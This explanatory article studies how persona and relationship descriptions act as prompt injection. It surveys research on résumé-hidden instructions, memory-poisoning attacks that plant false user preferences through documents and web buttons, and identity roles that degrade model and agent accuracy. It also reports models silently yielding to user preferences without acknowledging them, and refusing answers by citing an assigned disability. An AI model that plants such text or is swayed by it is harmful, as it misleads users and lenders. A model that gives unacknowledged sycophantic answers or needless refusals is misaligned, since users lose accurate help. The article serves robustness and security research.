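# Persona-based prompt injection: how descriptions of identity and relationship change language model decisions

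## What persona and relationship descriptions are

A persona description is text in a language model's input that describes who someone is. It may give the model a role, such as farmer or physics professor, or it may describe the user as sixty-eight, Hindu or a nurse. A relationship description states or implies the model's relationship to a person, such as adviser, colleague or friend. Companies write both kinds into chatbot products, users volunteer them, and memory features add them automatically. They deserve study because they can change a model's answers to questions they are irrelevant to. Someone with no right to instruct the model can also plant them in its input. This is a form of prompt injection, which is roughly the use of untrusted text to change what a model does against the wishes of those entitled to direct it.

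### The parts of a prompt

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. It processes its input, called the prompt, as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer one token at a time.

A chatbot's prompt usually contains much more than the user's question. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, describes the input as a conversation, which is a list of messages each labeled with its source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. Assistant messages are the model's earlier replies. Tool messages contain the output of programs the model has called, such as a web search. The application adds this output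 to the conversation, and the model continues from there.

A "system prompt" is the set of standing instructions that the operator of a service puts before the conversation, often out of the user's sight. Here the term covers both system messages and developer messages, which replaced system messages in OpenAI's models from o1 onwards, according to OpenAI's API documentation. The user turn is the message under the user label. The user may not have typed it, since OpenAI also describes that label as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model".

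Stored memory is information about a user that an assistant saves from earlier conversations and adds to later prompts. OpenAI's *Dreaming* dates ChatGPT's memory feature to April 2024. At first, the assistant saved facts mainly on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats, and the system it began to roll out in 2026 builds on that process. A detail that a user mentioned in passing can now appear in the prompt for an unrelated question months later.

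Users can also write a profile of themselves. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) includes the wording that ChatGPT then used to pass this profile to the model. The profile went in a second system message, between the model's general system message and the user's question. This second message described the profile as irrelevant to 99% of requests and instructed the model not to acknowledge it unless the request directly concerned it. So when a user types one line about a loan, the model may also receive her name, in a part of the prompt she doesn't see. At the time of the paper, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

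### Four kinds of description

Suppose someone asks a language model whether a loan application meets the lender's rule that debt payments may not exceed 36% of take-home pay. The applicant takes home $4,000 a month, already pays $900 a month on debts, and wants a loan that would cost another $500 a month. The application meets the rule, because the payments would total $1,400 a month, or 35% of take-home pay. A persona or relationship description can be added to this prompt in a single sentence.

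| Kind of description | Sentence added | Whom it concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigned role | "You are a farmer." | The model |
| User description | "I am a retired teacher." | The person asking |
| Description of a person being judged | "The applicant is a Muslim woman." | A third person |
| Relationship description | "You and I have been friends for years." | The model and the person asking |

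None of these sentences touches the arithmetic, and the answer should be yes every time.

*Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, divides the work into role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, and personalisation, where it belongs to the user. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2024) classifies the resulting biases. It distinguishes "persona bias", which arises when the model takes on an identity, from "personalization bias", which arises when the user reveals one. It also covers "subject bias", which concerns the people a text is about.

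Eloundou and colleagues similarly distinguish first-person fairness, which is fairness to the user, from third-person fairness, which is fairness to someone the system ranks or assesses, such as a loan applicant or job candidate. Older research on algorithmic fairness mostly studied third-person fairness. Eloundou and colleagues point out that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's, so a model that treats applicants evenly could still give some users worse help than others.

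Relationships fit poorly into any of these schemes. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, treat the relationship as a position that the conversation sets up. A request for personal advice makes the model an adviser and a debate makes it a peer, though no sentence states either role. A relationship description can therefore be implicit. A persona description can be implicit too. For example, "My name is Ashley" doesn't state a gender, but the name is associated with one.

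The kinds of description also overlap. "You are my doctor" both assigns a role and states a relationship. If the user is the loan applicant, a description of the user also describes the person being judged. Models also sometimes treat the user's identity as their own, which makes testing harder. Vijjini and colleagues report replies that began "As a physically disabled person, I cannot answer" when the prompt had described the user, not the model. They therefore compared several wordings and chose "You are a helpful assistant. I am", followed by the identity, because it best kept the two apart. If the prompts are worded carelessly, a study of user descriptions may partly measure the effects of assigned roles.

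### When the answer should stay the same

Two prompts that differ only in the description being tested form a counterfactual pair. If the description has no bearing on the correct answer, a robust model gives both prompts the same answer. Robustness in this sense can be tested without knowing the correct answer. If the model approves a loan for one applicant and refuses it for another with the same figures, one of the two decisions is wrong.

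*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) turns the requirement into a formula for assigned roles. Let M(p, T) be the model's score on task T under persona p, and M(∅, T) its score without a persona. The persona's advantage is M(p, T) − M(∅, T). For a set of irrelevant personas, such as names or favourite colours, robustness is the lowest advantage in the set, and it should be zero. This measures only the worst case, so it can miss personas that raise the score. If half the names raised the score and the other half left it unchanged, robustness would still be zero, although the model would be reacting to names.

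Deciding which descriptions are irrelevant is harder. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a removal test, which deletes the identity term and checks whether the information needed to answer the question has changed. The test has to be repeated for each question because the same attribute can be relevant to one and irrelevant to another. For example, "The applicant is sixteen" may well decide whether a bank can lend to her, but it has no effect on whether $1,400 is less than 36% of $4,000.

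Many differences pass the removal test and are legitimate. The right dose of many medicines depends on age, so a model that gave the same dose for a six-year-old and a forty-year-old would be dangerous. A model should also respond differently to a request for adult material if the user is a minor. A description can also settle what an ambiguous question means. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for the roster of "the Giants", a name that several sports teams share. If stored memory shows that the user follows the San Francisco baseball team, the assistant may give that team's roster without asking. Without such context, it should ask which team the user means.

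Responses can also legitimately differ in presentation. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) hold in *Who's Asking?* that a model may adapt its phrasing and complexity to the user but should keep the factual content the same. For conversations without a verifiable answer, Kelley and Riedl distinguish affective alignment, which covers tone, empathy and emotional validation, from epistemic alignment, which covers whether the model adopts the user's beliefs and gives up its own position under pressure. They think personalisation should ideally change only the affective side.

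Style and content are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. For example, making an answer shorter and plainer for a teenager also changes its content if the new version leaves out the warning about mixing two medicines.

A drop in accuracy that would be a failure when a description applies to the user can be faithful acting when it applies to the model's assigned role. Luz de Araujo and colleagues count education and expertise as attributes of a role that should affect performance. A model playing someone with little schooling should do worse on a knowledge test than one playing someone with a graduate degree, and an expert role should at least not lower performance in its own field. A user's education should not affect accuracy in this way. Someone who left school at twelve and asks which planet is largest should get the right answer, perhaps in simpler words.

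A single counterfactual pair can't separate an effect of the description from chance, because chatbots normally pick their words with some randomness and can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. Eloundou and colleagues describe a model that suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name. A quarter of random pairs will then show education for the woman's name and engineering for the man's, which looks like a stereotype, but another quarter will show the reverse, so the net difference is zero. Detecting a real effect requires comparing rates over many runs or many questions.

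Adding words to a prompt can also change the answer, regardless of what the words mean. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) controlled for this with two baselines, a prompt with no persona and a set of 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". If the answers for farmers and teachers differ no more than the answers for the paraphrases, the persona has had no specific effect. Paired prompts also keep everything but the persona fixed, while people from different groups write differently and ask about different things. Swapping a name in a finished question misses both differences.

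### Three measures

Three effects are easy to confuse and need separate measurements: a general loss of accuracy, a difference between groups, and a shift towards what the user believes.

The average shift is the mean score across all the descriptions minus the score with no description. Personalisation bias is the average distance of each identity's score from the mean over all identities. Zhang and colleagues write it as

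PB = (1/n) Σ |s_i − s̄|

where n is the number of identities, s_i is the model's score under identity i, and s̄ is the mean of those n scores. The vertical bars make every distance positive, so that a score above the mean cannot cancel one below it, and Σ adds the distances up over all the identities.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with no description, and 70, 74, 78 and 78 under four identities. The mean of the four scores is 75, so the average shift is −5 points. The scores are 5, 1, 3 and 3 points away from 75, and the average of these distances, 3 points, is the personalisation bias. Two other models with the same starting score show how average shift and personalisation bias can differ.

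| Model | No description | Under four identities | Average shift | Personalisation bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 70, 74, 78, 78 | −5 | 3 |
| B | 80 | 75, 75, 75, 75 | −5 | 0 |
| C | 80 | 85, 85, 75, 75 | 0 | 5 |

Model B's answers are worse by the same amount for everyone who mentions an identity. Model C gives two groups of users noticeably better answers than the other two, but a study that reported only the average would show no change. This difference between groups counts as identity-based bias when the task does not justify it.

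Papers calculate personalisation bias in different ways, so their figures are not always comparable. Vijjini and colleagues, who introduced the term, square the distances, average them and take the square root, which gives more weight to outlying identities. Model A scores about 3.3 on their formula, which can also combine accuracy and safety in one number.

Neither version can be negative, so random noise pushes both up. If a model were right 75% of the time under each of four identities, and each identity got a different set of 100 questions, luck alone would produce a personalisation bias of about 3 points on average, as large as model A's. A small bias measured on a small test is therefore weak evidence that a model treats identities differently. Using the same questions for every identity removes much of this noise, and larger test sets reduce it further.

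The pull towards the user's view is the share of changed answers that move to the answer the described user favours. Neither the average shift nor personalisation bias measures this. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each, and the user description makes clear which option the user prefers, always a wrong one. The model again drops from 80 correct answers to 75. Ten answers change, seven from right to wrong, two from wrong to right, and one from one wrong option to another. Eight of the ten move to the user's preferred option, so the pull is 80%. If the description had only made the model more erratic, about a third of the changed answers would have moved to the user's choice, because each had three other options to move to.

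With only two options, a changed answer must be the other option. The pull therefore means little unless the user favours the model's original answer about as often as the alternative, in which case the pull expected by chance is 50%.

A strong pull toward the user's view is a sign of sycophancy, which means agreeing with users when they are factually wrong. The pull need not lower accuracy, because users are often right. A model that scored 80% with no description would still score 80% if it adopted the user's view on every question and users were right 80% of the time.

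## When a persona description is a prompt injection

The name "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) described an experiment in which Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to translate a passage from English into French. The passage was a command to ignore the task and output a joke phrase instead, and GPT-3 output the phrase. According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble had reported the same weakness to OpenAI in May 2022 under the name "command injection", and there too the injected text was a command.

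Later definitions are wider. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the problem to how developers build applications. They join their own instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the reply as if the model had kept the two apart. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, defines prompt injection by its effect. In *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, it states that the vulnerability occurs "when user prompts alter the LLM's behavior or output in unintended ways". This definition requires neither a command nor an attacker.

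OWASP replaced that edition in August 2026. Prompt injection stayed in first place (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). The security vendor Invicti (2026) says the new entry also covers injected text that persists in a model's memory.

A prompt injection is direct when the person using the system types the text, and indirect when someone with no access to the system writes text that it later processes. In David C's example of an indirect injection, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in her CV to approve it, and the model follows the instruction. In the loan example, an applicant could attempt a direct injection by typing into the lender's chatbot, while a sentence hidden in a supporting document would be an indirect one.

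### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a badly built site runs them. Developers can fix this with parameterised queries, which mark part of a request as data so that the database never runs it.

David C explains that nothing in the way a language model predicts the next token distinguishes instructions from data. Developers can label the parts of a prompt and train the model to give some labels more weight. This gives the model a learned tendency to follow the right text, which is weaker than a rule that the software enforces.

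Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection. Three years later, David C thought it very possible that nobody would ever fully mitigate it. He suggested treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that a less privileged person can trick into using its privileges for them.

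*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on Schneier on Security, compares models with people. A fast-food worker judges a request partly by who is making it. A model receives trusted commands and untrusted input through the same channel, so most of its evidence about who is speaking is also text. This matters especially for persona and relationship descriptions, which are claims about who is speaking or who is involved.

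### The argument and the main objection

The case for counting some descriptions as injections has three premises.

1. Untrusted text that changes a model's behaviour against the intent of those entitled to instruct it is a prompt injection.
2. A persona description can be untrusted text even though it contains no command.
3. A persona description can change a model's behaviour against that intent.

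Therefore, a persona description can be a prompt injection. Most of the disagreement is about the first premise, which is a choice of definition. The second is hard to dispute, since anyone who can write a command into a document can write a description there instead. The third is an empirical claim that the experiments below bear on.

The objection is that an injection needs an instruction. Goodside's passage contained one, and David C describes the CV attack as data that the system executes as an instruction. On this view, a description that sways a model is a case of bias or misinformation. The narrow definition is also practical because it keeps the term from covering every false sentence in a document.

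The reply is that if the model doesn't process instructions and data differently, whether a human reader would call a sentence an instruction has little bearing on how it affects the model. Suppose one loan applicant hides an order in her file to approve the loan, and another hides a statement that she is an old friend of the bank's director. If the model approves both loans because of the hidden sentences, the lender has the same problem in both cases, but a filter that looks for commands would catch only the first. David C similarly warns against blocking known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. Rewriting a command as a description is one of those ways.

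Calling a forged payslip a prompt injection would be odd, even though it also gets a loan approved against the lender's wishes. The difference seems to be that the lender wants the model to rely on payslips, whereas an applicant's friendship with the director shouldn't affect the decision even if it is real. A model that calculates correctly from a false income is behaving as the lender intended, and a human clerk would have made the same mistake. The distinction is less clear when a description is partly relevant, such as a false claim to be a doctor in a question about medicines.

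### Four test cases

The definition can produce different verdicts on similar sentences, depending on who supplied them and why.

| Description | Who supplies it | Verdict if it distorts an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "You are a farmer", in a system prompt | The developer | Robustness failure |
| "I am a nurse", typed by a nurse | The user | Robustness failure |
| "I run a charity", in a résumé | The job applicant | Robustness failure if stated openly, attack if hidden from the recruiter |
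| A false fact about the user, in stored memory | An outsider | Attack |

The developer is entitled to give the model a role. If a farmer role makes the model worse at arithmetic, the product is defective, but nobody has attacked it.

Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, blur this distinction when they write that "simple prompt injections" can distort the decisions of an agent, a model that takes actions with tools, such as running commands or buying products. They set each role openly at the start of the conversation, in a user message followed by a scripted assistant reply, and their experiments involve no outsider or untrusted document. The large losses they report on some tasks are therefore robustness failures. The results suggest what a planted role might do, but the same sentence might have less effect in a web page or a tool result, which Cao and colleagues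 didn't test.

The nurse is entitled to describe herself too. If her profession changes the model's answer to a tax question, that is a robustness failure. But a user who falsely claims to be a nurse to get information that the operator reserves for professionals is working against the operator's intent. Many people would call this a jailbreak, which means getting round a model's safeguards. According to Wikipedia, Willison distinguished jailbreaks from prompt injection, while SC Media reports that OWASP's 2023 description tied the two closely together. Honest and dishonest users both type "I am a nurse", so no filter that reads only the text can tell them apart.

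Résumés are the hardest case. The employer has asked the applicant to describe herself, and her charity may be relevant to some jobs. If a true, openly stated sentence about it raises her score for programming, the model is at fault. The first premise, read literally, would still make this an injection, because the applicant isn't entitled to instruct the model and the employer didn't want the effect. It isn't an attack, though, because she did what the employer asked. An attack also requires someone to have placed the text in order to distort the score, and hiding the text is good evidence of that purpose.

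Akdemir and Levy, in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, found such text in real résumés on the job site Indeed in 2025. In every case they identified, the applicant had used very small white type to hide the text from human recruiters. Most of the hidden passages combined an order to the model with praise of the candidate.

Akdemir and Levy then tested ten texts of their own on five OpenAI models, using 1,564 job-applicant pairs. Each model rated how well the résumés met the employer's criteria, and an attack succeeded if it reduced the share of criteria that the model marked as having no supporting evidence. Five of the ten texts describe the candidate's hardships or good works, such as an illness or a charity. All five also urge the model to give a high rating, so the experiment can't isolate the description's effect. One model, o4-mini, resisted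 all ten texts without any added defence.

Planting a false fact about the user in an assistant's memory through a web page is the clearest attack of the four. The user is entitled to decide what the assistant remembers about her, and the stranger who wrote the page is not. It is an attack even if the saved sentence looks harmless, such as a statement that she prefers a certain brand. If the assistant had drawn the same false conclusion from her own messages, that would be an ordinary mistake.

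### User preferences that contradict the correct answer

The best evidence for the third premise comes from finance. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) at Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, tested whether background information about a user could pull a model away from a correct answer. They tested eight models on two sets of questions. In FinanceBench, the model is given the relevant company filings and must extract figures and reason about them. In FinanceAgent, it must find the information itself with tools.

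For each question, Zhao and colleagues gave a language model the reference answer and had it invent realistic information about the user that would push an assistant away from that answer. In one profile, the user's team uses a simplified formula to calculate how long a company takes to pay its suppliers. Another describes a senior analyst who has repeatedly rejected growth figures above 18% and can approve or reject AI tools for the whole team, and neither profile contains an order to the assistant.

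The researchers placed this information in the user's prompt or in a tool result, as if the model had looked the user up in a memory or personalisation system. They also ran a control with neutral information, such as a preference for dark mode.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | FinanceBench: no preference | In prompt | As tool result | FinanceAgent: no preference | In prompt | As tool result |
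| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Nano | 83 | 47 | 43 | 37 | 26 | 31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 49 | 79 | 67 | 52 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 45 | 61 | 62 | 48 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89 | 55 | 73 | 65 | 66 | 54 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 24 | 39 | 41 | 20 | 28 |
| GLM-4.7 | 81 | 27 | 45 | 51 | 27 | 40 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 79 | 27 | 35 | 50 | 12 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 | 32 | 33 | 47 | 6 | 8 |

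On FinanceBench, adding preferences to the prompt cut average accuracy from about 84% to 38%. Adding neutral information left it at 83%, so the extra words did not cause the drop. On FinanceAgent, preferences cut the average from about 53% to 32%. That drop is harder to attribute to the preferences themselves, because neutral information alone cut DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy from 47% to 34%. Zhao and colleagues write that no model was robust to the preferences, but adding them did not lower Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on FinanceAgent.

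The researchers compared these losses with the effect of open disagreement. In a rebuttal, the user rejects the model's first answer, whether or not it is correct, and asks it to try again. In a contradiction, the user also proposes a different, incorrect answer. (Their literature review swaps the two terms.) Rebuttals lowered scores by an average of 6 points on FinanceBench and 8 on FinanceAgent. Contradictions lowered them by 12 and 16.

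Preferences in the prompt lowered scores by 45 points on FinanceBench, much more than contradictions did. On FinanceAgent, they lowered scores by about 20 points, only somewhat more than contradictions, and contradictions hurt both Claude models more. The comparison also confounds content with timing, because the model sees the preference before it starts work and the contradiction after it has produced an answer. Defending a finished calculation may be easier for a model than avoiding a bad method at the outset.

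Some of the figures are uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on FinanceBench with preferences in the prompt is 62% in one of the paper's two main tables and 45% in the other. The table with the 62% score also lists 45% for contradictions, so someone may have swapped two cells. On FinanceAgent, the tables differ by 8 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 6 points for DeepSeek V3.2. Zhao and colleagues give no confidence intervals and say that FinanceAgent scores vary somewhat between runs.

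Some of the "wrong" answers may be what the user wanted. If a team uses the simplified formula, an assistant that follows it and says so is arguably doing its job, but its answer still counts as wrong because it differs from the reference answer. The measured loss is therefore probably larger than the true one. However, a model that accepts a false figure because the user believes it is still making an error.

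Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured whether the model admitted that the preference had influenced its answer, with another language model as the judge. The acknowledgement rate is the share of all answers that admit it. Their second measure, EWU, covers wrong answers only:

EWU = wrong answers that don't acknowledge the preference / all wrong answers

If a model gets 50 questions wrong and mentions the preference in 10 of those answers, its EWU is 0.8. A lower EWU is better. With preferences in the prompt, EWU on FinanceBench ranged from 0.52 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.85 for GPT-5 Nano, so users got no warning with most wrong answers.

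A preference in a tool result did less damage than one in the prompt for seven of the eight models on each set of questions. Zhao and colleagues add that models acknowledged the preference less often when it came from a tool result, but this is clear mainly for the GPT and Claude models on FinanceAgent, where acknowledgement fell from 12–25% to 0–4%. On FinanceBench, the average rate hardly changed, from 32% to 31%.

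The paper does not test an explanation for either effect. Developers may have trained the models to give tool results less weight than the user's message, which would explain the smaller loss of accuracy. An agent also collects many tool results and mentions only some of them in its answer, while a preference in the user's message is part of what the model is replying to.

EWU, the share of errors in which the model doesn't acknowledge the preference, may be high partly because it includes ordinary mistakes that the preference didn't cause. GPT-5.2 gets 13% of FinanceBench questions wrong even when it is given no preference. When the preference moves from the prompt to a tool result, the model's error rate falls from 51% to 21%. Ordinary mistakes then probably make up a larger share of the remaining errors, which would explain why EWU rises from 0.76 to 0.90. But the share of all questions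 that the model gets wrong without acknowledging the preference falls by half, from about 39% to 19%.

Claude Opus 4.5's results on FinanceAgent are harder to explain this way. When the preference moved to the tool result, the model's accuracy fell from 66% to 54% and its acknowledgement rate fell from 21% to zero. If that result is more than noise, the preference influenced the model's answers more, even though the model acknowledged it less.

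These experiments don't involve an outside attacker. A wrong answer based on an accurate profile would be sycophancy or over-eager personalisation, but the same profile would be an attack if a stranger had written it into the memory system. The model would receive the same tokens in both cases.

### False facts in stored memory

Companies already try to insert descriptions of themselves into AI assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. Typically, a button for summarising a page also sent the visitor's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some attempts tried to store whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft says that every case involved a real business rather than a hacker or scammer.

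These are counts of attempts, whose success varied by assistant and over time. Microsoft gives no success rate. Most of the attempts were about the company rather than the user, but they are relevant here because, as Microsoft notes, an assistant treats a planted entry as one of the user's own preferences.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied false memories about the user directly. In their scenario, the attacker controls only a document that the user gives to the assistant, and can't see the memory store or take part in later conversations. For the attack to succeed, the assistant must save the false memory, recall it in a later conversation, and act on it. The researchers tested the first step on 700 pairings of a document with a false memory, and the later steps on 400 of those memories in new conversations.

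When models managed their own memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved false preferences, beliefs and similar facts in 64% of trials, GPT-5.5 in 99.8%, and the other four models in 89% to 99.4%. Memories meant to change how an agent acts were harder to plant, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5% of them. The high rates depend on a text the researchers optimised for the attack. A cruder attack from earlier work never succeeded on Claude and succeeded less than 5% of the time on the two GPT models, but it succeeded 62% to 79% of the time on the other three.

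A planted preference mattered mainly when the later conversation was about the same subject. A separate program that selected memories added it to the prompt in 90% to 95% of related conversations, but in only 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. Once added to a related conversation, it affected the model's behaviour in 42% of cases for GPT-5.4 and up to 85% for DeepSeek V4. Over all three steps, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations. Some assistants put every stored memory into every prompt, so a planted preference also reaches unrelated conversations.

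Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks on the public versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did in 22 of 25. These figures show that real products are vulnerable, but they overstate how often attacks succeed because the researchers chose from attacks that had already worked.

The study bears on the objection that an injection needs an instruction. In its attacks, a document instructs the assistant to save something to memory. The saved memory can be a plain description, for example that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. The attack therefore includes an instruction, but only the description is left by the time the memory causes harm. Pulipaka and colleagues found that false memories worked best when they resembled useful context, such as a preference or a work requirement, because the model could follow them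 while still appearing to help.

Invented personal attributes were among the harder things to plant, and commercial preferences were among the easiest. The overall rates may therefore overstate the risk from a false identity, such as a wrong age or religion. The later steps would also depend on whether that identity came up.

Planted text can stay in an agent's memory for a long time. In one case in *MemoryDojo* (2026), an instruction about email that entered memory in the first session was still in the agent's input before the twentieth. In another, the search for relevant memories missed the planted entry, but a harmless fact linked to it brought it into the prompt anyway. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the harmful text need not appear in the user's current question. A defence that checks only new messages and documents would miss harmful text already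 in memory.

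## Roles assigned to the model

Most experiments on assigned roles copy what developers do. The researcher gives the model a role openly and then measures how well it works.

### Early results on identity roles

*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of whether an identity role changes a model's ability to reason. It tested GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and two versions of GPT-3.5 under 19 roles covering race, gender, religion, disability and political affiliation. The models answered questions from 24 datasets. Most of these were exam questions in subjects such as chemistry, law and medicine, and one was a programming test.

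The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored on average 33% lower, in relative terms, in the role of "a physically-disabled person" than in that of "an able-bodied person". The difference was significant on 23 of 24 datasets. As "a Religious person", the model lost 69% of its accuracy on college chemistry. The roles of man, woman and Caucasian caused no significant overall loss. When asked directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, the same model answered that it does not.

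When the model was assigned the role of a disabled person, 58% of its errors were refusals to answer, some of which cited the disability as the reason. The rest were ordinary wrong answers with no sign that the role was responsible. A developer could discover the role's effect on them only by running the same questions without the role.

The wording of the role instructions probably lowered accuracy further. One of the three instructions told the model that its responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which encourages the model to guess what a disabled person can do. But the instruction alone did not lower accuracy, since the control role "a human" scored about the same as no role. Each score was an average of nine runs because the models' answers varied even at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model always choose the most probable token.

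Gupta and colleagues count a role as biased if it significantly lowers the model's score on at least one of 24 datasets. By this count, all 19 roles were biased in the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, about 80% in the June version and in Llama 2, and 42% in GPT-4 Turbo. The criterion is lenient because each dataset adds another chance of a false alarm. If each had an independent 2.5% chance of showing a significant drop by luck, about 45% of harmless roles would count as biased (1 − 0.975²⁴). The significance test may have been stricter than that, but the 42% is weak evidence of a problem in GPT-4 Turbo. Luck can't explain the GPT-3.5 results, where some roles significantly lowered the score on 20 or more datasets.

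Later work also found smaller effects in stronger models. Luz de Araujo and Roth tried 162 roles on seven models in 2024. Averaged over three datasets, the gap between the best and worst roles was 21 points for GPT-3.5 and under 5 for GPT-4, the smallest gap of the seven models. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 scored 39 points higher as an asexual person than as a person with a fascist ideology. Some of that difference may be faithful acting, since a model playing a fascist would probably voice false beliefs. With the control roles, which were paraphrases of "a helpful assistant", scores mostly stayed close to those with no role.

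### Roles given to agents

Cao and colleagues extended this research to agents, whose mistakes are actions as well as wrong answers. They tested GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B under 23 roles, made up of three genders, six races or places of origin, six religions and eight professions. The agents worked on five benchmarks:

- ALFWorld, household chores in a simulated home described in text
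- WebShop, buying a product that meets a description
- Card Game, a strategy game against a simple computer opponent
- OS Interaction, tasks that require operating-system commands
- Database, questions that require SQL queries

The user message that assigned each role began with "From now on, you are a", and the scripted reply offered help and asked for the user's question. The researchers left out both turns in the baseline condition.

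The largest changes came in the card game. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 71.2 to 45.0 when its role was "from Africa". Cao and colleagues report a 26.2% degradation, but the drop is 26.2 percentage points, or 37% of the original score. The table gives the card-game scores for all six race and origin roles.

| Role | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No role | 78.2 | 71.2 | 61.7 |
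| Black | 70.9 | 65.6 | 45.8 |
| White | 66.7 | 77.0 | 37.9 |
| Asian | 67.0 | 47.8 | 57.9 |
| From Africa | 70.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| From Europe | 70.1 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| From America | 59.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 |
| Mean of the six roles | 67.4 | 58.9 | 48.1 |

The same roles had much less effect on the two technical benchmarks. Database scores never changed by more than 3 points, and most operating-system scores stayed within about 4 points of the baseline. Some roles raised scores. For example, when DeepSeek-V3 was assigned the role of a Black person, its score rose from 31.9 to 38.2 on operating-system tasks and from 86 to 92 on household chores.

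Religion and profession produced equally mixed results. In the card game, DeepSeek-V3's score fell to 48.5 as a Christian but beat its baseline as a Jewish person, while GPT-4o-mini did slightly better as a Christian. On household chores, GPT-4o-mini did worst as a laborer, DeepSeek-V3 improved as a doctor, and Qwen3 did best as a student.

### How much of this is chance

Cao and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests, but most of the scores indicate how many tasks were used. Every ALFWorld score for the race and origin roles is an even number, which suggests 50 tasks worth two points each. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the collection of agent tests that several of these benchmarks come from, lists 50 household tasks in its test set. The other scores also fit AgentBench's task counts. GPT-4o-mini's 34.0% on operating-system tasks is 49 out of 144, and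 its 50.7% on databases is 152 out of 300.

On household chores, GPT-4o-mini therefore completed 26 of 50 tasks with no role. Its rise to 56% under "from Africa" means that it completed two more. The standard error of a score, roughly how far it would typically move if someone drew a new set of similar tasks, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.52 × 0.48/50) ≈ 0.07

where p is the share of tasks completed and n is the number of tasks. A change of 4 points is small next to a standard error of 7.

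The gender results rest on equally few tasks. GPT-4o-mini completed 23 of 50 household tasks in the male role, 28 in the female role and 29 in the non-binary role, or 88%, 108% and 112% of its baseline. The male agent failed only three more tasks than the agent with no role, but Cao and colleagues attribute its poor result to stereotypes about housework.

The card game is harder to check because Cao and colleagues don't say how many games they played. AgentBench's test set has 20 games. In each, two teams of four fish fight, and the overall score is 0.7 times the share of games won plus 0.3 times a measure of damage done. Luck affects the results because some fish have a 30% chance of dodging any attack. With 20 games, the variation in wins and losses alone would give each score a standard error of about 7 points.

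| Benchmark | Tasks in AgentBench's test set | Standard error of one score | Largest change under a race or origin role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card Game | 20 | about 7 points | 26.2 points |
| ALFWorld | 50 | 5 to 7 points | 6.0 points |
| OS Interaction | 144 | about 4 points | 6.3 points |
| WebShop | 200 | depends on partial credit | 3.0 points |
| Database | 300 | about 3 points | 2.7 points |

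Cao and colleagues conclude that strategic reasoning is more vulnerable to roles than technical work is. But the card game has far fewer tasks than the technical benchmarks, so its scores would vary more by chance alone. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

If each card-game score comes from 20 games, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 11 points, and DeepSeek-V3's drop of 26.2 points is about two and a half standard errors. That would be fairly strong evidence if "from Africa" were the only role tested, but 23 roles and three models give 69 comparisons in the card game, and 345 over all five benchmarks. Among 69 independent comparisons, chance alone would produce one drop of about this size on average. The evidence is stronger if Cao and colleagues played 20 games of each of the two versions that AgentBench scores and averages, because the drop would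 then be more than three standard errors.

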